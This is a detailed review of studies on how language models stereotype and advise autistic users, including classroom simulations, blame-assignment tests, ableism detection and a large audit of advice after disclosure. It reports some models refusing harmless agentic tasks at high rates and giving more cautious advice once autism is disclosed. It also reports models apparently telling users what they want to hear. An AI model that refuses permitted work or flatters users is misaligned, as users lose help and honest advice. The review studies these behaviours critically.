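| Question | Student answering | Partner | "Yes" |
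|---|---|---|---|
| Were there difficulties with your partner? | Non-autistic | Non-autistic | 43% |
| Were there difficulties with your partner? | Non-autistic | Autistic | 58% |
| Did you treat your partner differently because they are autistic? | Non-autistic | Autistic | 77% |
| Did you treat your partner differently because they are not autistic? | Autistic | Non-autistic | 39% |
| Did you have difficulties because your partner is autistic? | Non-autistic | Autistic | 35% |
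| Did you have difficulties because your partner is not autistic? | Autistic | Non-autistic | 76% |

In GPT-4o-mini's explanations for these answers, non-autistic students were patient and "particularly attentive", checked on the autistic student's progress and broke complex ideas into simpler ones. Autistic students became anxious or overwhelmed if nobody made such allowances, and were grateful when somebody did. One explanation included the concern that Wolfgang's attention to detail could slow the whole group down. None included such concerns about the non-autistic students. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent.

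The difference between 43 and 58 per cent is the best numerical evidence, because the question was the same for both kinds of partner and didn't mention autism. But it fits either account, since the double empathy problem also predicts more difficulty in mixed pairs, and real students might well report that difficulty. The researchers would have needed two autistic students in the same group to tell the accounts apart, and no run had more than one.

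One model played everyone, so the last two rows of the table give its guesses about the same conversations from two sides. They don't show that autistic students notice problems their partners miss. The model's written reasons mostly trace the difficulty to the autistic student's needs, which is evidence against reading the 76 per cent as blame for non-autistic partners.

Several questions also presuppose a difference. Asking whether Maria treated Alex differently "because of Alex's autism" suggests that she might have, and a model that tends to agree with suggestions will report a difference. Nobody asked the same question about an irrelevant trait, such as left-handedness, so it is unclear how much of the 77 per cent is due to autism and how much to the wording.

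The wording of the scales may explain another apparent contradiction. On average, the non-autistic students rated how much autism influenced their behaviour at 7 out of 10, while the autistic students rated how differently others treated them at only 2. But only the autistic students' scale mentioned discrimination at its top end, so extra patience could reasonably score low on that scale and high on the non-autistic students' scale.

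The one-sided division of labour in the written reasons is the result that still stands after these objections. It comes from a single small model, and the researchers recommend repeating the test on newer ones such as GPT-5. Newer work on a different group also found portrayals of dependence. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports that five leading systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, wrote stories that portrayed people with intellectual disabilities as childlike and in need of supervision.

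### Who should communicate better?

Autistic people already use chatbots to interpret messages and sort out disagreements, so a model's judgment of who caused a misunderstanding can matter in practice. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgments with 300 two-line dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and three autistic people, one of them on the research team, reviewed and revised them.

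The second speaker always replied directly or literally. In some dialogues they missed a hint. When asked "Did you check if there are any tickets left?", they answered only that they had checked. In others they took a figure of speech literally. For example, one asked whether anyone was bleeding after hearing that a man's words "cut like a knife". In the rest they were blunt. When a friend was thinking of taking up photography, the speaker replied, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

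The researchers then asked GPT-4o, as a "communication expert", whether the first speaker, the second, both or neither needed to improve. They repeated the test with extra sentences in the prompt. One sentence described one of the speakers as autistic. Another told the model to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", which treats autism as a valid form of human variety. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose only the second speaker.

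| Second speaker's reply | No extra sentence | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity stance | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a hint | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Takes a figure of speech literally | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Is blunt | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

Mentioning autism therefore considerably reduced the blame for missed hints and literal replies. For blunt replies, the fall from 77 to 70 per cent was small enough to be due to chance. Some answers stated that autism made no difference to the second speaker's duty to be considerate. Others treated the first speaker as the autistic one and criticised the second for being too harsh or giving too little detail.

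Without the extra sentences, some of GPT-4o's criticism was reasonable. It often took the literal replies for sarcasm, which is how many people would read a question about bleeding. The remark about photography is discouraging no matter who makes it, and plenty of autistic people might agree. Haroon and colleagues did not ask any people, autistic or not, to judge the same dialogues, so we don't know how far GPT-4o's verdicts differ from people's.

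GPT-4o put sole blame on the first speaker in at most 2 per cent of the dialogues of any type, whatever the prompt, which is harder to defend. It also almost never chose "both", although the double empathy problem would suggest a shared failure. When it blamed the second speaker less often, it answered "neither" instead. That is kinder to the second speaker, but somebody has clearly misunderstood something in the dialogue about the knife. The direct speaker also always came second, so the model may partly have been faulting whoever replied. Swapping the roles would have tested this.

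In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 quarrels between couples, then chose one partner in each to be autistic and rewrote the conversation to match. It portrayed the autistic partners as logical and practical, but they missed the emotional point and apologised once somebody had explained it. GPT-4o often made them responsible for the quarrel. In one case it suggested that breaking a laptop "might have been an impulsive reaction stemming from overwhelming feelings". The researchers don't count how often each pattern occurred. The instruction to pick one partner may also have made the model more likely to choose the one at fault.

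### Recognising myths and insults

A more basic test is whether models can identify common false claims about autism. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) tested 178 people in Spain and the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 statements, such as "Autistic people have no empathy". They report error rates of 36 per cent for the people and 45 per cent for the models.

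These figures are doubtful. The paper lists the people's answers to each statement, and these imply that only about 24 per cent were wrong. The reported 36 per cent is closer to how often people agreed with the statements overall, including the true ones, so the comparison may not measure errors. The paper doesn't list the models' answers to each statement.

There is better evidence on whether models recognise hostility towards autistic people. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 Reddit sentences containing words related to autism or disability, along with the surrounding sentences. Nine trained undergraduates, at least three of them neurodivergent (a broader term that includes autism and ADHD), judged whether the sentences were ableist. Three of them read each sentence, and the majority decided. They classed 242 sentences, about 10 per cent, as ableist.

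Four small open models then classified the same sentences. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of ableist sentences that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Llama 3 scored between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the prompt, and Gemma 2 and Mistral between 0.19 and 0.34. DeepSeek, the only one designed to reason before answering, scored between 0.55 and 0.59. Llama 3's score rose by two-thirds when the prompt asked whether a sentence was "anti-autistic" instead of the nearly synonymous "ableist toward people with autism".

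The students often disagreed with each other too, with an agreement score of only 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.11 between DeepSeek and the students. Many disputed sentences used medical terms or stereotypes, such as labels for how well an autistic person "functions". A stranger may use such a label as an insult, while an autistic person asking for advice may use it as an ordinary description, and the surrounding sentences did not always show who was writing. Low scores therefore partly reflect uncertainty about the right answer. The models were also far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of how those chatbots would perform.

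*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, had ten small open models rewrite the Reddit sentences as an autistic person and as a neurotypical one. Many outputs were unusable, and some contained only a heading. Both personas made the text more cheerful, by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers blame safety training for distorting the autistic versions, but the measured differences were tiny, and they did not compare models before and after it.

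The follow-up also compared the models' judgements on 15 sentences with those of two autistic adults. In one sentence, the writer asked whether "autism speak" had been good "back in the day". The two adults recognised this as a sincere question about Autism Speaks, an American charity that many autistic people criticise, but one Mistral model interpreted the phrase as the way autistic people talk. In another sentence, the writer joked about their mother's refusal to believe they were autistic. DeepSeek classed this as ableist, a similar mistake to Claude's with the comment that objected to a slur.

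## What changes when a user says they are autistic?

BlenderBot 2.0, an early chatbot from Meta, replied to the message "I'm an autistic dad" by saying it was sorry to hear that and asking whether the user had any hobbies that helped him cope. The message came from HolisticBias, a set of about 460,000 test sentences. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) made the set in *I'm sorry to hear that* by combining nearly 600 descriptions of people with nouns such as "dad" and 26 sentence patterns. The chatbot also said it was sorry to hear that a woman was hard of hearing, and it told a left-handed grandmother that it was one too.

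The researchers picked these replies as illustrations, so they can't show how common such sympathy was. They define bias as any difference in a model's output between groups, and leave the question of harm to be judged case by case. A change in advice is much harder to spot than misplaced condolence, because "stay at home tonight" may be sensible for the person who receives it.

### Twelve stereotypes and two options

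Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured such changes on a large scale in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, using 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research. Ten are mostly unflattering: that autistic people are introverted, dangerous, difficult, obsessive, unemotional, weird, mean, unintelligent, uninterested in romance or bad at socialising. The other two are that they are creative and honest.

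For each stereotype, the researchers wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the introversion dilemma, colleagues invite the user for drinks, but the user feels drained after a long day and asks whether to decline or join them. In the obsessiveness dilemma, friends are choosing a film, and the user can suggest a favourite they have seen ten times or accept a friend's unfamiliar choice.

Six models then each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, which made 120 scenarios per stereotype. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, all released between July 2024 and April 2025. The same models gave the advice, and had to answer "A" or "B" and then add a reason.

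Each scenario came in four versions, in which the user either did not describe themselves, disclosed autism in one of five wordings, claimed the stereotyped trait (for example, "introverted"), or claimed its opposite ("extroverted"). Every model answered each version of each scenario ten times, giving 1,200 answers for each combination of model, stereotype and version, and about 345,000 in total.

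The versions with traits help to explain why a model's advice changes. Suppose a model more often tells autistic users to refer an upset friend to a therapist instead of comforting the friend themselves. An assumption that autistic users have poor social skills could explain this, but only if the model's advice depends on users' social skills. Gemini's advice did depend on them. It recommended comforting the friend in 84 per cent of answers to users who claimed good social skills and 35 per cent of answers to users who claimed poor ones. The figure was about 65 per cent whether or not users disclosed autism, so in these scenarios Gemini did not advise autistic users as if they had poor social skills.

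Stating the trait instead of its opposite changed the advice by more than chance would explain in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Disclosing autism did so in 36 by the paper's count, or 35 according to its detailed tables.

The figure of 64 is less impressive than it sounds, because the models built the dilemmas around the trait and later responded to it. In their sample instructions for writing scenarios, the researchers explained that comforting a friend was probably right for somebody with good social skills, and referring the friend to someone else was probably right for somebody with poor ones. This is good enough for a measuring instrument, but it doesn't show that the dilemmas real users bring to a chatbot depend on these traits.

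### How large is the change?

The researchers summarise each change with a disclosure gap:

disclosure gap = |p_with − p_without| / (the larger of p_with and p_without)

Here p_with is the share of answers that recommend an option when the user discloses autism, and p_without is the share when they don't. A gap of 0 means no change, and a gap of 1 means that the option appears in only one of the two sets of answers. The trait gap uses the same formula to compare users who claim a trait with users who claim its opposite.

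Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest disclosure gap for invitations. It recommended declining in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3 per cent) when the user said they were autistic and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5 per cent) when they did not. The difference is 58.8 percentage points, and dividing it by 74.3 gives a gap of 0.79.

The relative gap is smaller if one counts how often the same answers advised joining. Claude recommended joining in 308 answers with disclosure (25.7 per cent) and 1,014 without (84.5 per cent). The difference is still 58.8 points, but dividing it by the 84.5 per cent rate without disclosure gives only 0.70.

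Counting a different option can even reverse the order of the models. On films, Gemini's gap is 0.33, the smallest of the six models, if one counts the advice to pick the favourite. It is 0.86, the largest, if one counts the advice to try something new, which fell from 435 answers to 59. The formula also doesn't show whether a recommendation became more or less common. Plain percentages avoid both problems, so the table gives the share of answers that recommended the more cautious or familiar option, first without disclosure and then with it.

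| Model | Decline the invitation | Choose the favourite | Stay at home instead of dating | Avoid a confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
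| Qwen3 235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |

When users said they were autistic, the share of answers that recommended declining an invitation rose from 35 to 74 per cent across the six models. Claude's advice changed most because, without that disclosure, it was the model most likely to recommend that a tired user go out for drinks. After disclosure, it was about as cautious as the others.

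The changes on familiar choices were just as large. Those on dating were smaller, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Five models became 4 to 13 percentage points more cautious about confrontation, such as demanding an apology from a stranger who bumps into the user. GPT-4o-mini became slightly less cautious, though that could also be due to chance.

A difference of 4 points is statistically significant here because there are so many answers. But 1,200 answers to 120 scenarios are weaker evidence about advice in general than answers to 1,200 different scenarios would be, so the smallest differences may not appear in other situations.

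Disclosing autism changed no model's advice on intelligence, meanness or honesty by more than about 4 percentage points. The result for intelligence is the most informative, because all six models responded when users described themselves as intelligent or unintelligent. Claude advised giving up on a hard problem in 85 per cent of its answers to users who called themselves unintelligent and 37 per cent of its answers to those who called themselves intelligent. It gave that advice in 57 per cent of its answers whether or not users disclosed autism. The result for meanness is less informative, because most of the models had not responded to the trait itself and nearly always told users to speak up about a colleague's mistake.

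### Does "autistic" stand in for a stereotype?

The simplest explanation of these results is that the word "autistic" triggers the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, so the model gives the advice it would give an introvert. If so, the two labels should change the advice most for the same invitations. For instance, either label might greatly change the advice about going to a loud bar but barely change the advice about a quiet lunch.

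Wohn and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each model and stereotype, the correlation between the trait gap and the disclosure gap across the 120 scenarios. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two gaps rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The averages were low for every model:

| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 |
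| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.01 |

Some individual correlations were much higher, such as 0.60 for Gemini on familiar choices, 0.55 for Claude on invitations and 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini on creative ideas. The researchers conclude that stereotypes explain part of the change but that something else often influences it more.

The low averages are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They include stereotypes such as low intelligence, where disclosure changed almost nothing, leaving little for the trait gap to correlate with. Each scenario's gap is also calculated from only ten answers per version. If a model recommends an option once in ten answers with disclosure and never without it, that single answer gives the gap its maximum value of 1. This noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The correlation would also be zero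 if disclosure moved the advice by the same amount in every scenario, however strong the stereotype.

The raw counts are better evidence against the simple account. If models took "autistic" to mean only that the user was probably introverted, the word should affect their advice less than an outright statement of introversion. GPT-4o-mini recommended declining invitations in 54 per cent of its answers to users who called themselves introverted, shy, timid, reserved or antisocial, and in 77 per cent of its answers to users who said they were autistic. Autism had the stronger effect on invitations in five of the six models, and the effects were equal in Gemini. On familiar choices, autism had a stronger effect than words such as "obsessive" and "inflexible" in all six. The models may have treated autism as an extreme form of these traits, or they may have connected it with something the trait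 words leave out, such as exhaustion after noise and company.

The counts also undermine the paper's conclusion that most models treated autistic users as dangerous. DeepSeek recommended confrontation in 69 per cent of its answers to users who called themselves dangerous, violent or threatening, and in 62 per cent to those who called themselves calm or peaceful. Disclosing autism lowered the figure from 67 to 57 per cent, so DeepSeek's advice moved away from what it told users who called themselves dangerous. Llama followed the same pattern. Gemini and Qwen gave users who called themselves dangerous no reliably different advice, so their advice to autistic users can't be evidence that they assumed those users were dangerous. Claude was the only model that recommended confrontation reliably less often both to users who called themselves dangerous and to users who disclosed autism.

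For dating, the words that stood for a lack of romantic interest included "ugly" and "unattractive" as well as "asexual" and "unromantic". A model that discourages a user who says "I am ugly" is responding to something other than a lack of interest in romance. The trait gap for dating therefore mixes two stereotypes, which makes a poor match with the disclosure gap hard to interpret.

### Caution, medicine and agreement

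Wohn and colleagues discuss several other possible causes. One is general caution, where a model responds to any sign of vulnerability by recommending the less risky option. This fits the advice on invitations, dates and confrontations, but it fits the other results less well. After disclosure, GPT-4o-mini more often told users to push for an unusual idea in a group project (from 70 to 82 per cent) and to demand that a colleague stop an annoying habit (from 71 to 80 per cent), neither of which is the safe choice. Caution should also have made the models more likely to recommend giving up on a hard problem, but it didn't.

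Another possibility is that the models treat autism as a medical condition and the user as a patient who needs rest and protection from stress. Several of the 11 autistic adults the researchers interviewed thought that answers sounded more clinical after disclosure, but they were commenting on a few examples that the researchers had picked, so this impression still needs testing. A medical view of autism would explain why the models recommended rest but did not question the user's intelligence, though it explains their answers about films less well.

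The models may also have been telling users what they were assumed to want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, and post-training can encourage it because people tend to rate answers they agree with more highly. The results for traits hint at this. Four of the six models were more likely to recommend complaining about a colleague when the user claimed to be difficult, rude or annoying than when the user claimed to be pleasant. Advice meant to help difficult users get on with others would probably recommend complaining less often to them than to pleasant users.

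The wording of the dilemmas makes sycophancy a more plausible explanation. In the original invitation scenario, the user is tired and unsure about going. In the dating one, they are anxious and not sure they want to go. A model could take a disclosure of autism as a reason to give that reluctance more weight. The audit included no comparable set of scenarios in which an autistic user was looking forward to the party. It therefore shows that these models are much more likely to side with a user's hesitation if the user says they are autistic, but not that they generally tell autistic people to avoid parties.

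These explanations overlap, because a model that tells autistic users what they want to hear has to guess what autistic people want, and that guess may itself be a stereotype. The models' written reasons don't show which explanation is right. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason may only be a justification of the letter already given. In the interviews, participants disagreed about a separate question, whether the different advice is welcome.

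### How far the results reach

The models in the audit had to choose between going and not going, so a mild preference and a firm recommendation counted the same. Participants in the interviews found this forced choice unrealistic. A real adviser would often reject both options. Somebody who is tired but likes their colleagues could go for an hour and leave early, and a chatbot answering freely might well suggest that.

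The instructions for writing scenarios also specified dilemmas with no obviously better option. A small extra consideration can change a close decision, so disclosing autism probably has less effect on questions with a clear answer. Language models wrote the scenarios and no autistic user had asked for the advice, so it is unknown how often real users' questions are this close.

Each scenario was also a single message. In a longer conversation, a model could ask what the user finds tiring, or take into account an earlier comment that they enjoyed the last party. The messages also disclosed autism without saying why it was relevant. An autistic person would more likely give a reason, such as the bar being loud, and the model would then have a fact about the user as well as a label.

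These limits make it hard to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary use. But they don't account for the effect itself, because all six models received the same scenarios with and without the disclosure, and the answers about invitations and films changed by 27 to 59 percentage points.

### Would any personal detail have done the same?

Only one group of prompts described the user, so some of the change might come from adding a personal detail of any kind. Testing more scenarios would not rule this out. An experiment on mental health shows why this matters.

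*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that required several steps and software tools. Some prompts contained only the task. Others began with a short biography of the user, a project coordinator who liked reading and films and sometimes travelled. A third set added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the biography. The tasks included 176 harmless ones, which a model has no good reason to refuse.

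Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 per cent of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1 per cent with the plain biography and 46.0 per cent when the biography included the mental health condition. More than half of this increase of 18 percentage points came from the plain biography, which described the user as a project coordinator with ordinary hobbies. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the whole increase to disclosure.

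The remaining 8 points are uncertain. Yildirim compared eight models, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. After a standard correction for this, adding the mental health sentence to the biography had no reliable effect on any model's refusals of harmless tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused most often when the user disclosed a condition, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 refused almost nothing in any version. The harmless tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, so they may have looked more suspicious than everyday requests, which would help explain why Opus refused so many even without a biography.

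Yildirim also tested disclosures of a physical disability and a chronic health condition on three models. These did not consistently have the same effect as disclosing a mental health condition. That might mean the models respond to mental health in particular, but the evidence is weak if the mental health effect is itself unreliable.

In Kamruzzaman and Kim's hiring test, every candidate's profile included a reply to the same question about disability. The models' preference for candidates without a disability therefore can't be due to the mere presence of a personal detail.

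The audit of autism had no plain biography, but its trait versions can partly replace one because they also added a description of the user. In all six models, users who called themselves outgoing received less advice to decline invitations than users who gave no description. If any description made models more cautious, they would have received more. Users who called themselves attractive or romantic were told to stay at home about as often as those who gave no description, and users who called themselves easygoing or flexible were hardly ever more likely to be told to stick with a favourite. The results on invitations, dating and familiar choices are therefore probably not just an effect of adding a description.

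Claude recommended confrontation in 65 per cent of its answers when it had no information about the user. This fell to 52 per cent for users who said they were autistic, but it fell further for users who called themselves calm (48 per cent) or dangerous (43 per cent). Gemini's answers had the same pattern, so for these two models, the change that followed a disclosure of autism may have little to do with autism.

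### Profiles of neurodivergent users

The autism audit tested models that are now old, but a newer study addresses some of the same questions. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 24 requests, including some for task plans or technical explanations and some from users in distress. Some requests asked for help with masking, or hiding autistic or similar traits to pass as neurotypical. One user, whose boss kept telling them to "read the room", asked how to force themselves to act more normal.

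The models gave free-form answers under three conditions. In the first, they had no information about the user. In the second, they had a profile of a user with ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. In the third, they had the profile and explicit instructions, such as to break tasks into steps and not to advise the user to mask. The profile was in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's message, so it was more like a saved setting than a remark in conversation.

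With the profile alone, the answers had about 1.6 more headings on average and were slightly longer. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one in every two answers. Some of Wohn and colleagues' participants also noticed that answers became more structured and specific after disclosure. But the profiles also listed the user's preferred format, level of detail and tone, so the model may have added headings to follow those preferences, and might have done the same for a neurotypical user who asked.

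The profile made almost no difference to advice about masking. Two language models scored how strongly each answer encouraged it, from 0 to 4. Claude's average rose from 0.56 without a profile to 0.58 with one, and GPT-5's fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Instructions not to recommend masking lowered Claude's scores by 44 per cent and GPT-5's by 36 per cent. The averages are low partly because they cover all the requests, most of which had nothing to do with masking.

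Gupta and Buryi pooled the four profiles, so their results don't show how the models treated autistic users in particular. No neurodivergent people assessed the answers. More importantly, they did not measure whether a profile made the models more likely to advise against parties, dates or anything else, so their results can't be compared with the earlier audit's to show whether newer models still do this.

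The scores for stereotyping were close to zero under every condition, and Gupta and Buryi take this as evidence that models are not broadly patronising towards neurodivergent users. They also report that the two judges agreed on stereotyping no more often than chance would predict. This is less serious than it sounds, because two judges who almost always give a zero have very few other scores on which they could agree. A more basic problem is that each judge read one answer at a time, and so would have had no reason to mark Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice to skip the drinks as a stereotype. The pattern appears only when 892 such answers are compared with 186.

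## Is different advice for autistic users bias or help?

A user who tells a model they are autistic presumably wants the answer to take that into account. Whether different advice is a fault therefore depends on what the user hoped to gain by mentioning autism and whether the advice suits them.

### Why autistic people ask chatbots for advice

Autistic people often use chatbots for help in dealing with other people. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024) collected 55,114 posts, comments and replies from discussions of AI in Reddit forums about autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia between November 2022 and January 2024. They read 1,653 of these entries closely. Of those from the autism forums, 35 per cent concerned communication, such as getting the tone of an email right or understanding why somebody had behaved a certain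 way. Emotional well-being came up in 28 per cent, and some users described the chatbot as a listener that did not judge them. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), which analysed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, found similar uses, and also that people used ChatGPT to validate their autistic identity.

Wohn and colleagues, who ran the audit of advice to autistic users, describe a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which some autistic participants felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice. Others in that study did not disclose it because they feared stigma or a data leak. Wohn and colleagues also cite Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) as evidence that some people feel able to discuss autism with a chatbot without being judged. *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, the 2025 paper, draws on neurodivergent people's accounts of their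 own use of generative AI.

Carik and colleagues list "overly neurotypical" replies among the main problems, but by their percentages this complaint appeared in only about 1 per cent of the entries from autism forums. That figure may understate the problem, because people who post about ChatGPT probably like it more than most people do, and a user may not notice that an answer assumes a neurotypical reader.

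### A chatbot against a disguised human

*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's advice with a person's. Eleven autistic workers discussed their own problems at work with GPT-4 and with a graduate student presented as a second chatbot. The student had three years' work experience and had asked a specialist how to support a neurodivergent colleague. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 5.75 out of 7, against 4.2 for the student. The preference remained among the last five participants, for whom the researchers slowed GPT-4 down and kept its answers to about the student's usual length.

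Much of GPT-4's appeal came from things other than its advice. Nine participants liked the numbered lists and clear layout, and seven liked the speed. One said of its tone, "It's awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot." Five participants felt they had nobody to ask for help with communication at work, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions had hurt her.

A counsellor who trains autistic students for work then spent two and a half hours reading the conversations. She thought some of GPT-4's advice was excellent, including a suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor. But she objected to the advice to "be approachable", because an autistic reader may not know what that involves, and neurotypical people would usually take it to include eye contact. She also found the advice too optimistic, because it covered how to ask a supervisor for adjustments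 but not what to do if the supervisor refused.

Later papers, including the one by Wohn and colleagues, attribute these worries to "practitioners", but only this one counsellor raised them. Nobody checked what happened to participants who followed the advice, so the study can't show whether the counsellor or the participants judged it better.

Only two of the 11 participants told GPT-4 they were autistic. According to Jang and colleagues, it then gave somewhat less advice that required masking. The audit found nearly the opposite fault, with models changing their advice too readily. The two results are compatible because the participants mostly asked how to do something, such as make contacts at a conference, whereas the audit asked whether to do it. A model can be too cautious about whether an autistic person should go to a party and still give advice that is too demanding for them once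 they are there.

### What eleven autistic adults thought of the audit

Wohn and colleagues interviewed another 11 autistic adults, aged 22 to 65 and all in the United States. Participants only had to identify as autistic, but all had a formal diagnosis. The interviewer, Caleb Wohn, is also autistic and said so at the start.

Each participant first saw three charts from the audit showing how often models recommended each option when users did and did not disclose autism. Each chart came with a model's written reason for one of its answers. Participants then read three pairs of longer, free-form answers. In each pair, one answer was to a user who had disclosed autism and the other was to a user who had not.

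Several participants thought the advice models gave after a user disclosed being autistic held autistic people back. One said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Another, reading an answer with a cold tone, asked, "Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?" (Spock is the unemotional half-alien in *Star Trek*.) When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking somebody out, one woman was furious and said "this sort of advice could have really negative effects on the person". A man responding to the same scenario said "it kind of makes sense".

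Others welcomed the caution. One woman said she would rather not be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said such advice might make her feel more confident because it would draw on more information than she had herself.

Wohn and colleagues call this conflict the safety-opportunity paradox, though it is closer to an ordinary trade-off. The same participant sometimes found the changed advice helpful in one situation and paternalistic in another. Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would disclose their autism when asking a model for personal advice. Only one said he would not. One woman planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended.

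These interviews are good evidence that both reactions exist and of the reasons behind them, but they can't show how common either reaction is. A random sample of 11 autistic adults would have only a 4 per cent chance of missing a view held by a quarter of autistic adults (0.75^11), but a 31 per cent chance of missing one held by a tenth. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and Reddit forums about autism. The study included no teenagers, although Wohn has said that worry about young users partly motivated it.

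Petrova (2026), in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, quotes Wohn, who grew up autistic, as saying that it would have been tempting at the time to talk to something that "seems objective".

The researchers also chose the examples, and participants were judging advice to an imaginary user. Someone who resents cautious advice on a stranger's behalf may still welcome it for themselves after a bad week. Experience with chatbots could matter too. The woman who was furious and the man who mentioned Spock never use language models, while the people who defended the caution use them at least a few times a week. Regular users may be better able to judge how useful the advice is, or they may have liked such advice to begin with, and eleven interviews are too few to tell which.

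### Understanding or persuasion?

Some participants became more sympathetic once they read a model's reasons. One woman had assumed from a chart that the model's reasoning was condescending. When she read that the reason was the autistic person's comfort, she concluded, "I jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality." A man who had noticed bias in the charts thought the longer answers were more helpful than harmful.

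These participants learned something and were right to reconsider if the reasons explained why the advice had changed. But the audit required the model to choose first and give its reason afterwards, and the reason covered only one answer. Comfort is a sensible reason for a tired person to stay at home, but it also applies to a tired neurotypical person, so it doesn't explain why models gave the two users different advice. The chart showed that difference, and the written reason drew attention away from it.

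The man may instead have changed his mind because the longer answers could suggest a compromise, which may have made them better advice. Everyone also saw the charts first, so it is hard to rule out an effect of the order.

A fairer test would give some participants a reason for going out and others an equally polished reason for staying in. If both groups found their advice sensible, they would mostly be responding to how it was written rather than what it recommended. Nobody has run this test with autistic users. But participants in the study by Jang and colleagues liked GPT-4's layout and tone, which suggests that presentation matters a good deal, and Wohn told Petrova that "AI is very good at seeming reliable".

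The reason a model gives for its advice can be useful even if it did not cause the advice. If a model recommends staying at home because bars are loud, a user who likes loud bars can see that the advice doesn't apply to them, which would be harder to tell from the recommendation alone.

### Should a model ignore the disclosure?

Wohn and colleagues argue that it would also be a failure for a model to give autistic users exactly the advice it gives everyone else, because people are unlikely to mention autism unless they expect it to affect the answer. The counsellor's objections support this argument. Standard advice is already written for a certain kind of reader, and an autistic user who receives it unchanged may have to work out alone what "be approachable" means.

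The counterargument is that a diagnosis reveals little about what a particular person wants to do on a given evening. One interview participant said of advice based on group patterns, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". One autistic employee may dread drinks after work, while another may have waited months for an invitation.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the model would need to know. Suppose the evening has a probability p of going well. A good evening is worth B to the user, a bad one costs C, and staying at home counts as zero. Going out is the better choice if

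p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the user should go whenever the evening is more likely than not to go well. If a bad evening would mean days of exhaustion, C might be three times B, and the user should go only if p is above 75 per cent. If the user is lonely and badly wants friends at work, B might be three times C, and any p above 25 per cent would be enough.

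Disclosing autism gives the model some evidence about C, how unpleasant a bad evening would be, since many autistic people find noise and company tiring. It reveals much less about B, the value of a good evening. Wohn and colleagues note that social isolation leads many autistic people to chatbots, and for those people B may be large. If the model accounts for C but not B, its advice to them will be too cautious.

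The effect also accumulates over repeated decisions. In the audit's invitation scenarios, the models recommended declining 35 per cent of the time when the user did not disclose autism and 74 per cent when they did. Somebody who received 40 such invitations and always followed the advice would accept about 26 without disclosing autism and about 10 after disclosing it. Declining any one invitation might be reasonable, but missing 16 more chances to get to know colleagues could leave the person more isolated. This calculation assumes that the user is tired and hesitant every time, as in the audit, so it exaggerates the effect for most people.

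Wohn and colleagues conclude that the same advice may seem biased to one user and personalised to another. Users do experience the advice differently, but a user's approval doesn't show that the advice had a good basis. If a waiter brings every elderly customer the soft food menu, some will be pleased, but the waiter has still guessed their needs from their age. The woman who feared burnout had a good reason for caution, but the model would have given the same advice to an autistic user who had no such fear.

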